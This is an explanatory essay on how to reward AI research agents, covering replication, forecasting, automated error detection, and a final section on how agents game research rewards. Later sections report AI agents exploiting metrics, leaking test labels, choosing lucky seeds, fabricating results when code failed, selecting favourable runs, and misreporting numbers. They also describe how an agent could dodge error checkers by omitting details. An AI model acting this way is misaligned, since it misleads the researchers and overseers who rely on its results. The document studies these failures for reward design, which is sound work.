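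A fixed list of choices will miss some that matter. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses didn't fit their list of categories, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. Some choices are so small that an analyst may not notice making them. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), the way a program broke ties when sorting changed which records counted as first occurrences.

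Selective analysis is a different problem, because every choice in the final report can be defensible even if the agent tried 50 combinations of choices to find that one. A grader also has to see the abandoned attempts. Bertran and colleagues' auditor could see them because it read the whole record of each run, and it flagged searching for favourable analyses much more often in the runs it rejected.

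Before using a grader as a reward, a trainer would want to compare it with human judgment. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a possible source of labels. For one claim from each of 100 studies, at least five researchers independently reanalysed the data, and peers assessed whether their methods were statistically appropriate. A grader that often disagreed with those peers about which analyses were sound would be a poor choice for training, even if it usually reached the same conclusion about the claim.

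## Can replication serve as a reward?

Even careful analysis of one dataset can't show whether a pattern in it was a fluke. Replication tests this by repeating the study with new data, whereas reproduction only reruns the original code on the original data. Reproducing the restating study would catch a mistake in counting the errors, but replicating it would require collecting answers to 1,000 new problems.

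Replication is appealing as a reward because it exposes practices that reviewers rarely see. If a researcher tries 20 useless wordings and reports the one that seemed to work, that wording has only a 5% chance of seeming to work again, and an invented effect would be no more likely to replicate. Rewarding replication would also counteract the incentive to seek citations, since in some fields findings that fail to replicate are cited more.

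### When one criterion passes and another fails

Researchers most often call a replication successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Another criterion is whether the replication's 95% confidence interval includes the original effect. A looser version uses a prediction interval, which also allows for sampling error in the original study.

These criteria can conflict. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals. One replication met the significance criterion but failed the confidence-interval criterion, because its effect was so large that the whole interval lay above the original estimate.

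More often, the replication finds a smaller effect. The restating study cut the error rate from 30% to 24%, a drop of 6 points. Here is how two invented replications of it would fare:

| New problems per condition | Drop in errors (95% interval) | Significant? | Interval includes 6 points? | Within prediction interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.5 points (0.7 to 4.3) | Yes | No | Yes |
| 200 | 5 points (−3.7 to 13.7) | No | Yes | Yes |

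A trainer who used significance would reward the first finding even though the original effect was probably exaggerated. A trainer who used the interval would reward the second, mostly because 200 problems are too few to contradict the original result. An agent that could choose the sample size of its own replication would have an incentive to choose a huge sample under the significance rule and a tiny one under the interval rule, so someone else has to set the size.

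A reward of 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failed one also discards information. Seven of the 18 economics replications did not find a significant effect, and all seven would score 0. In three of them, the effect was still significant when Camerer and colleagues combined the new data with the original, while in the other four it was close to zero.

### How often published findings replicate

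*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated, with new data, 100 psychology studies, 97% of which had originally found significant effects. A 2018 project led by the economist Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

The newest results come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to The New York Times (2026), a DARPA official wondered whether AI could predict which studies to trust, but researchers first needed far more replications to learn from. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers in fields ranging from education to sociology.

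| Project | Sample | Significant in the same direction | Size of effect relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | 100 psychology studies | 36% | About half |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | 18 economics experiments | 61% | 66% |
| Camerer's second project, 2018 | 21 social science experiments | 62% | About half |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | About 42% |

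Tyner and colleagues applied 12 other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on which they used. The highest figure came from pooling the new data with the original data, which favors the original finding because the original data already support it.

A rate of 49% doesn't mean that half of the findings were false, because a replication is more likely to miss a real effect if it is much smaller than the published one. Most of the replications were large enough to detect an effect of the published size almost every time, but published effects tend to be inflated. Journals favour significant results, and samples that happen to overstate an effect are more likely to produce them.

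A successful replication also doesn't show that the original interpretation is right. Tyner and colleagues point out that both studies can share the same confound. Without the unrelated passage, the restating study's misleading result would probably replicate too.

Reproduction takes fewer resources than replication but can't replace it. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE reproduced 74% of 143 papers at least approximately, and 91% of those that shared both data and code. It also reports that SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. Rewarding reproducible code would teach an agent to keep its files in order, which is useful, but the result could still be a fluke.

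### Can anyone predict which findings will replicate?

SCORE began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and published its main results in 2026. It started replications of 198 papers and finished 164. The modest training run described earlier would produce about 3,000 times as many outputs, so a trainer would need to predict the results of most replications instead of running them.

One way to estimate whether a study will replicate is a prediction market, in which people trade shares that pay out only if it does. The share price serves as the estimated probability. Another way is a survey, in which people give their estimates directly. Either method has to beat the base rate, the score someone would get by giving every study the same answer.

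Camerer and colleagues ran both a market and a survey before their replications. The average estimated chance that a study would replicate was 75% in the market and 71% in the survey. None of the 18 studies was below 50% in either, so both methods in effect predicted that all of them would replicate, and 11 did. The survey ranked the studies fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 between its estimates and the outcomes. The market's correlation was 0.30, which could have been chance. The original studies' sample sizes and p-values, which take almost no effort to collect, were at least as informative.

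SCORE's human forecasters predicted replication better than its automated systems did. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked forecasts from markets and structured group discussions against 37 replications. Results for machines are mixed. *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Metascience 2019) claimed that a model trained on 96 replicated studies matched prediction markets. But *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji et al., 2026) evaluated three automated systems for SCORE and found that none could separate claims that replicated from those that didn't.

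The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition for automated methods. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* gives the median results for the competition's first two rounds. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Forecasters | Claims tested | Accuracy | Accuracy from always saying yes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE's markets and surveys | 37 | 73% | About 50%, if typical of SCORE | 0.76 |
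| SCORE's discussion groups | 37 | 68% | About 50%, if typical of SCORE | 0.76 |
| Competition, first round | 132 | 51% | 52% | 0.53 |
| Competition, second round | 130 | 63% | 55% | 0.66 |

Some of the improvement disappeared in the third round, which used health research. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25, the Brier score for always forecasting 50%. The teams had learned from fields where slightly more than half of claims replicated, but only 46% did in this round. This difference explains little of the decline, since forecasting 55% for every claim would have scored 0.257. With only 41 claims, much of the rest could be luck.

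Even so, the forecasts were somewhat informative. Of the fifth of claims that the third-round models rated most likely to replicate, 61% did, compared with 29% of the bottom fifth. A trainer could use such forecasts to decide which findings deserve a real replication. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets consistent Brier scores below 0.20 as the target for making automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research.

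Language models can also forecast replications by simulating a study's participants. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models answer the questions from 14 behavioural studies, then checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best model, Mistral 7B, achieved an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so if "replicates" counts as the positive answer, predicting that every study would replicate would score 78%.

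Replication forecasts may improve, but a model trained to score well on them would still be optimizing a proxy. A small p-value and a large sample are good signs in an honest paper, but a model that writes papers without running studies can make up both.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that markets have some predictive power but running replications is much more informative.

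### Testing the obvious pays best

Suppose a trainer could replicate everything, and an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. If its studies have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, it will find 80 of the 100 true effects. With a 5% false-positive rate, it will also get 45 false positives from the other 900 hypotheses. So 80 of its 125 positive findings, or 64%, are true.

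If 90% of the hypotheses are true, the agent finds 720 true effects and gets five false positives, so over 99% of its positive findings are true. It got this result by choosing hypotheses that were already likely to be true, not by being more careful or running better experiments.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each positive finding that replicates and nothing otherwise, and the replications have the same power and false-positive rate. It will earn about 0.07 per hypothesis in the first case and 0.58 in the second, nearly nine times as much for testing obvious hypotheses. It would therefore expect to earn more by testing whether larger models make fewer arithmetic mistakes than by running anything like the restating study.

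Finding safe hypotheses may not take much skill. Social Science Space's *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication* (2020) describes research at the University of Amsterdam in which people without training in the field could predict which social science findings would replicate. If they can often do this from a description, a model in training could probably learn to do it too.

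Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the best replication rate for a field. Exploratory research should produce many dead ends and an occasional large success, while a finding that guides policy needs to be much more reliable. A reward that simply increases with the replication rate would push every agent away from exploratory research and towards more reliable findings.

### Paying more for surprises

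An obvious fix is to give larger rewards for findings that seemed unlikely beforehand. If a hypothesis had a prior probability of p, the trainer could give a reward of log₂(1/p) when it replicates. A finding with a 50% chance would then get a reward of 1, and one with a 10% chance would get 3.3.

| Prior chance that the hypothesis is true | Positive findings that are true | Expected reward per hypothesis, flat payment | Expected reward per hypothesis, weighted by surprise |
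|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 94% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.58 | 0.09 |

The weighted reward favours hypotheses whose truth is uncertain, which seems closer to good judgment. But if the agent sets the prior, it can test a hypothesis that is 90% likely, claim it was only 10% likely, and raise its expected reward from 0.09 to 1.91. Expected information gain creates the same incentive to feign ignorance.

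An outside panel or forecasting model could set the prior instead, but the agent could then earn reward from any claim to which the panel or model assigns too low a probability, however trivial the claim. The competition results suggest that automated priors would contain large errors that the agent could exploit.

Weighting by surprise also directs more money to findings for which one replication is weak evidence. Among hypotheses with a 1% chance of being true, about 28% of the findings that pass both the original test and the replication are still false. A second independent replication would reduce this to about 2% but add to the cost.

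Rewarding negative results that replicate would make it less risky to test a bold idea. But an agent could then earn reward by testing absurd hypotheses and correctly reporting that they fail. When only 10% of hypotheses are true, almost 98% of negative findings are correct.

Another fix follows from Tyner and colleagues' view that the real problem is overconfidence. The agent could state the probability that its finding will replicate, and the trainer could score that probability with the Brier rule. The agent could then honestly report that a finding is unlikely to replicate. But an agent that chooses its own questions would still prefer easy ones, as it would with other forecasts.

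A simpler approach is to give every agent in a GRPO group the same question and reward the ones whose conclusions hold up in new data. This rewards them for designing and interpreting a study well, but training them to choose what to study requires another signal.

### How well AI agents do the checking

If agents could replicate studies reliably, producing the signal would take far fewer resources. They already do well at reanalysing existing data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tested language models on 180 published studies. The models couldn't produce a usable estimate for 11 of them. For the rest, they reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, although they came close to the original effect size in only 24% of studies. On the subset that people had also reanalysed, the models agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time,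 compared with 83% for people.

An agent that agrees with the original more often than people do isn't necessarily better. One that confirmed every published claim would score 100% on agreement but would be useless as a reward.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage et al., 2026) avoids this problem by including claims that failed to replicate. It uses 39 claims that SCORE's researchers had tested on new data, of which 20 had replicated and 19 had not. An agent received the paper, the claim and the new data, planned and ran the analysis, and decided whether the claim had replicated. It matched the human verdict on 30 of the 39 claims (77%) with GPT-5 and on 49% with GPT-5-mini. Always answering yes would have matched 51%. With only 39 claims, the 77% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Newer models may do better.

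Finding new data was much harder. Suitable data existed on the web for 19 of the studies, but the GPT-5 agent found all the sources it needed for only three of them. The studies outside these 19 were experiments that needed new participants. So for much of social science, agents can reduce the work of analyzing data but not of collecting it.

Research on language models is an easier case, because the agent can generate the data. Replicating the restating study would take 3,000 new answers from a model. Doing this for all 512,000 outputs in the modest training run would take about 1.5 billion answers, but replicating 1% of them would take about 15 million. Many studies would take far more resources to replicate, and some claims in alignment research are about systems that nobody has built yet.

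The replicating agent also has to avoid repeating the original agent's mistakes. If it reuses code that miscounts errors, it will miscount them in the new data too and wrongly confirm the result. Writing new code from the paper's description would avoid that mistake but introduce others. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld the human replicators' code and had the GPT-5 agent write its own, the agent's verdicts matched the human verdicts less often.

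## Can automatic error detection serve as a penalty?

Replication needs new data, but some mistakes are visible in the paper itself. If the restating study reported 240 wrong answers out of 1,000 as 22%, a reader could tell that something was wrong without repeating the study. Software can look for such mistakes in seconds, and a trainer could lower a model's reward for each one found.

### Errors that arithmetic can catch

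The most reliable checks recompute one number from others in the paper. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, and the first two determine the third. A program called statcheck extracts all three from the text, recalculates the p-value and flags any mismatch. Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 1.80, p < .05. The correct p-value is about .08, so the result isn't significant. Statcheck allows for rounding. It would accept t(28) = 2.0, p < .05, because the unrounded t could be as high as 2.05.

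Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals and found results it could read in 16,695 of them. Of these articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had one that changed whether the result was significant. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent, and 1.4% were inconsistent in a way that changed whether the result was significant.

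The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported mean is possible. Suppose 25 people each give a whole-number rating from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48, so no set of ratings could produce 3.47.

*The GRIM Test*, which introduced the method, reports a trial on 260 psychology articles. Only 71 contained means that the test could check, but 36 of those had at least one mean that looked impossible, and 16 had several. The test works only on whole-number data with a known sample size. With 100 people or more, every mean with two decimals is possible, so the test finds nothing. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint, describes cases where people applied the test wrongly.

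Even these flags need interpretation. Typing F = 1.203 instead of 12.03 makes a correct p-value look badly wrong, and statcheck can also flag p-values that researchers properly corrected for multiple testing. Checks are even less reliable when a program has to search for outside information. The checking program in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) caught 67 of 68 planted broken references and citations with no false alarms. But when it ran all its checks on real papers, a language model classified 14% of 379 leading findings as true, 60% as false, and the rest as uncertain. Most of the false findings came from looking up references by title.

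### What language models find

Language models can look for errors that a formula can't check for, such as an invalid step in a proof. They were bad at this until recently. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, all serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error, and all the others were counted as false.

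A year later, in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested error detection on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Their tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the harder ones, found 89.7%. They used a more lenient grader than Son and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and they don't report how many of the flags were wrong.

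Other researchers plant errors in papers to know exactly what a detector should find. The best systems now catch roughly 70% to 80%:

- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93.
- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the best system caught 71.6%.
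- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints. The best system caught 70.6% in astrophysics and another caught 81.1% in machine learning.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones researchers make. Results also depend heavily on the detector. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, three leading models given the same one-sentence prompt differed by about 50 percentage points. A small model fine-tuned on about 79,000 conference reviews caught less than 2% of the errors in either field, so a model trained on reviews may work poorly as a reward.

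### Auditing published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. They counted only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. They used a second GPT-5 call to try to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and the average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

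Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the flags and confirmed that 263 (83%) were real mistakes. Most were minor, but they judged 86 substantive. The flags came from 60 papers in which the checker had already reported a potentially serious mistake, so the share of correct flags could be lower in ordinary papers. The checker also found 60% of the 90 errors the researchers planted in their own papers. If published papers in other fields are similar, some of the flags that Son and colleagues counted as false were probably right.

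At under $0.50 per paper, checking all 512,000 outputs of the modest training run described earlier would cost less than $256,000. But a penalty for having any mistake would be almost useless, because the checker flagged at least one in 99.2% of the papers. At that rate, all eight papers would get the same penalty in about 94% of GRPO groups. The penalty would have to depend on the number or severity of the mistakes.

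Two 2026 conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning, offered authors a check of their papers by a Google tool before submission. The tool reviewed over 4,700 papers. Among authors who answered a survey, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML reported that it had found a theoretical problem that took more than an hour to fix. But only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML found its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

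### When most flags are wrong

Suppose 10% of the claims in a model's papers are flawed, and a detector catches 60% of the flawed claims but also flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 60 of the 100 flawed claims and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Only 60 of its 150 flags, or 40%, are correct.

The answer depends heavily on how common flaws are. Here is the same detector on better and worse papers:

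| Claims that are flawed | Flags that are right | Unflagged claims that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 31% |
| 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.4% |

A detector that did well on published papers could therefore do badly on a model's papers late in training, when the model makes fewer mistakes. Published false-positive rates can also mislead. Most systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' study had a rate below 10%, but this is the share of flags that were wrong. The calculation above uses the share of sound claims that the detector flags, which requires counting the sound claims.

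A penalty can still push in the right direction when most flags are wrong. If each flag costs 1 point, a flawed claim costs 0.6 points on average and a sound one costs 0.1, so replacing a flawed claim with a sound one saves half a point. The trouble is that sound claims cost something too. Consider a paper with 20 claims, two of them flawed:

| What the model does | Correct flags | False flags | Average penalty |
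|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Corrects both errors | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Drops half of its claims at random | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Dropping claims lowers the penalty more than correcting every error does, and it takes no skill. Dividing the penalty by the number of claims would remove the incentive to drop claims but encourage padding. Adding 20 trivial claims that the detector never flags would halve the penalty per claim, from 0.15 to 0.075, while correcting both errors would lower it only to 0.10.

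False alarms are also more common for some kinds of content than others. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged one paper for using the letter Z for a probability vector, even though the paper defined it that way. A model in training would learn to use more familiar notation, which does little harm. But in Zubeldia and colleagues' study, the leading systems' flags on mathematics were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues. A model penalised by such a detector could learn to leave the mathematics out.

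Requiring a second detector to agree would help. If both have the error rates above and make their mistakes independently, 80% of the flags they share would be correct, but together they would catch only 36% of the flawed claims. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a badly converted equation could mislead both. Human confirmation is more reliable but slow. At 4.7 flags per paper, the modest run would produce about 2.4 million flags, and checking each for five minutes would take 200,000 hours.

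### Why a clean report is weak evidence

A confirmed error can be decisive for the claim it affects. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged the proof of a theorem about neural networks in a 2021 conference paper, and a human reviewer then found a counterexample, so the theorem was false as stated. In another paper, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

The absence of flags is much less informative. In the 10% example, it only lowers the chance that a claim is flawed from 10% to about 5%, and it doesn't show whether the claim matters. If the restating study had left out the unrelated passage, every number in the paper could still be correct. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, novelty and significance from their benchmark because these are hard to score objectively.

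Nguyen and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They ran review systems on conference papers from 2021 and 2022 and counted the comments. In pairs of a strong and a weak paper, the best system made more comments on the weak one 83% of the time, counting ties as half. However, most of these pairs compared extremes, such as the most cited papers and rejected papers that were never accepted elsewhere. When papers the conferences had highlighted were paired with randomly chosen rejected ones, the figure was 66%, and the margin of error included chance.

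The comments covered overstated claims and vague methods as well as errors. Among existing papers, few mistakes may be a sign of careful authors who also choose good questions and run good experiments. Training a model to avoid mistakes could break that link, because the model can learn to proofread without learning to do either.

### Hiding the details

A model can lower an error penalty by making fewer mistakes or by giving the detector less to check. Litvak's results suggest that the second would work well. Systems easily caught his first set of planted errors, so he had to delete text to make the test harder. Seven of the final 100 errors escaped every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, he removed the details of its preregistration (a plan filed before the study) and the statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omissions.

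The arithmetic checks are just as easy to avoid. When Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with a manual search of 49 articles, it extracted only 67.5% of the results. Most of those it missed were in tables or had an extra number between the test statistic and the p-value, so an agent could avoid the check by changing the format. GRIM is even easier to pass, because rounding the impossible mean of 3.47 to 3.5 makes it possible: 87 divided by 25 is 3.48, which also rounds to 3.5.

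Human authors already leave out many of these details, whether or not they mean to hide anything. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* cites an earlier finding that about 31% of results in high-impact journals lacked a p-value, degrees of freedom or test statistic.

Removing visible mistakes can also make later human checks harder. Jayaram and colleagues warn that when authors use AI to fix obvious problems, weak papers may look stronger than they are and be harder for reviewers to recognise.

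### Requiring data, code and full statistics

A trainer can discourage omissions by penalizing them more heavily than errors. For example, a paper could receive no reward unless it reports the sample size, test statistic, degrees of freedom and exact p-value for every test and includes the data and code. This is easier to enforce on AI agents than on people because the trainer controls the computer on which the agent works and can save the data, code and logs without relying on the agent to provide them.

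A program with access to the original data can recompute every mean and p-value directly, so the agent couldn't hide errors by rounding results or moving them to a table. Recomputing them would also expose invented numbers that are consistent with one another, which statcheck and GRIM would not detect.

Checking whether the code does what the paper describes is harder. *SciCoQA* (2026) tested this on papers in language processing and computer vision. When the models reported a mismatch between paper and code, GPT-5 was right 88% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 94%. But GPT-5 found only 51% of the known mismatches, and Gemini only 41%. A penalty based on such detectors would miss about half of the mismatches, though newer models may find more.

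A list of required details also covers only what its author thought to include. The list could require full results for every condition in the restating study, but a model that never ran the condition with the unrelated passage would have no results to withhold. The trainer could require each paper to name a rival explanation and describe a test of it. A program can check that the paper includes both, but deciding whether the model chose the right explanation to test takes research judgment.

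## How do research agents game rewards for good research?

A model that only writes papers can raise its reward through wording and omissions. A research agent also writes the code, runs the experiments and decides which numbers to report, so it has more ways to look successful. *RIDAR* (2026), which describes a monitor for such agents, defines an integrity violation as anything that makes research look more successful than it is, including honest mistakes.

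Most documented cases of reward gaming are of four kinds. An agent running the restating study could fabricate results by reporting 240 errors without testing anything. It could select favourable runs or benchmarks by repeating the study ten times and reporting only the best result. It could exploit the metric by using a quirk in the scoring program that marks wrong answers as right. It could also report real numbers but overstate what they show.

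### Nine agents and one score

The fullest account of agents exploiting a metric comes from an Anthropic project that also made real progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find ways of training a strong model with labels only from a weaker one. People may one day face a similar problem when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

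The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The student is the strong model trained with the weak model's help, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is right 80% of the time, a student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

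This comparison favours the agents somewhat. The two people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set guided their search. Suppose training luck gives a student's test accuracy a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 100 attempts would then score about 2.5 points too high, which would raise the PGR in the example from 0.75 to 0.88 without a better method.

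The agents progressed faster and reached a higher PGR when each started from a different broad research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. In smaller development runs, they did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from detailed ideas written in advance. When they planned their own work, they used little compute to test an idea's main assumption before running full training.

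Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may need diversity more than taste, if taste means only choosing directions that produce good results. However, people supplied the directions in the more successful setting, and each training run took less than two hours. An agent can try many directions when feedback is that quick, but feedback on most research questions is slower.

The researchers applied two discoveries from the chat task to checking answers in mathematics and code, adjusting settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best one worked on both. The other, which relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

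One idea had a PGR of 0.78 on small models. They also tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, so a high PGR on small models didn't guarantee a useful method for a large one. They suspect they extracted the model's preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

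The agents also found several kinds of hack. They used shortcuts in the data that predicted the labels without the weak teacher, repeatedly chose lucky random seeds, and extracted information about the test labels from the scoring service. On the coding task, they found the labels by running the code, without using either model. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

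The 0.97 came from the chat task, which the researchers chose because it was harder to hack than the other two. They recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely held-out datasets, as they did in the transfer experiments.

Newer models also exploit metrics. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a task in which agents try to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Claude Fable improved on the best earlier solution by 22.0% according to the scoring program, but without the reward-hacking changes, the best run improved on that solution by only 7.6%.

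### Numbers without an experiment

Early research agents often fabricated results when their code failed. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 open-ended research tasks from machine-learning workshops. They had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of the tasks. In eight of those, it reported results that came from synthetic or placeholder data.

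In one case, according to the logs, the agent couldn't get the experiment to run, so it generated simulated results and continued as if they were real. This happened even when the instructions explicitly prohibited fabrication. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes a different system that wrote about additional experiments it had never run. These appeared in secondary analyses, where a reader is less likely to notice them.

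Later agents differ widely. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers, then compared each paper with its code and outputs.

| Agent | Papers that didn't match their code or outputs | Papers with too little evidence | Score from the paper alone | Change when reviewers also saw code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
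| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 41% | 4.93 | −0.42 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 26% | 5.45 | −0.85 |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 82% | 4.24 | −0.86 |

Claude Code led Codex by 0.52 points when an AI reviewer saw only the papers, but by 0.09 when a different set of AI reviewers also saw the code and logs. Claude Code's papers failed to match their evidence about six times as often as Codex's, yet a reward based on the paper alone would have clearly favoured Claude Code.

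More recent models have the same problem. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, 15 open scientific problems each. An AI judge found integrity failures in 114 of the 135 submissions. Six agents had integrity failures on every problem, while one had them on only four.

Most of these failures may come from misreporting real results rather than fabricating them. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. The researchers also had a second AI judge grade 30 submissions, and it passed twice as many as the first, so the measured failure rate depends heavily on the judge.

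### Choosing easy benchmarks and lucky runs

A paper can mislead even when all its numbers are real, if the agent chose them from many results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2. They invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of symbols, so neither system could know the datasets in advance.

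The systems first chose from 20 datasets of varying difficulty with meaningless names. When the AI Scientist-v2 was shown the best earlier score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, 18% did. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets listed, regardless of which datasets they were.

Luo and colleagues then examined how each system picked its best project from five candidates. A fair choice would ignore test scores, because researchers set test data aside for a final check. They reversed the test scores but left the training and validation scores unchanged. The AI Scientist-v2 had never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, but after the reversal it did so 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems' selection mechanisms had access to the test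 scores, so the developers' design was partly responsible for these choices.

Some runs also changed the data. In one experiment, 20% of the test labels were wrong, so even a perfect method should have scored about 80%. Two runs of the AI Scientist-v2 reported 100%. In several runs, the system used only part of the supplied dataset or created its own, and the papers sometimes didn't disclose this.

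More recent agents select runs too. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the 2026 study InnovationEval found that agents launched many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluators removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

### Honest agents with poor judgment

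Agents can also produce bad research without gaming anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in tabular data that make a model unreliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for computing.

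The agents completed all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken systems. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the two results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with reasonable ideas but abandoned them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and neither started over when its approach failed.

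The agent working on changed data also overclaimed. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a huge leap. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* gives examples of overclaiming from positive results, in which papers described findings that weren't evident from their own figures.

AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews might help train research agents, but they can't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected every paper, because both papers were bad.

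No significant reward hacking was found in the logs. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case because it was instructed to check their work.

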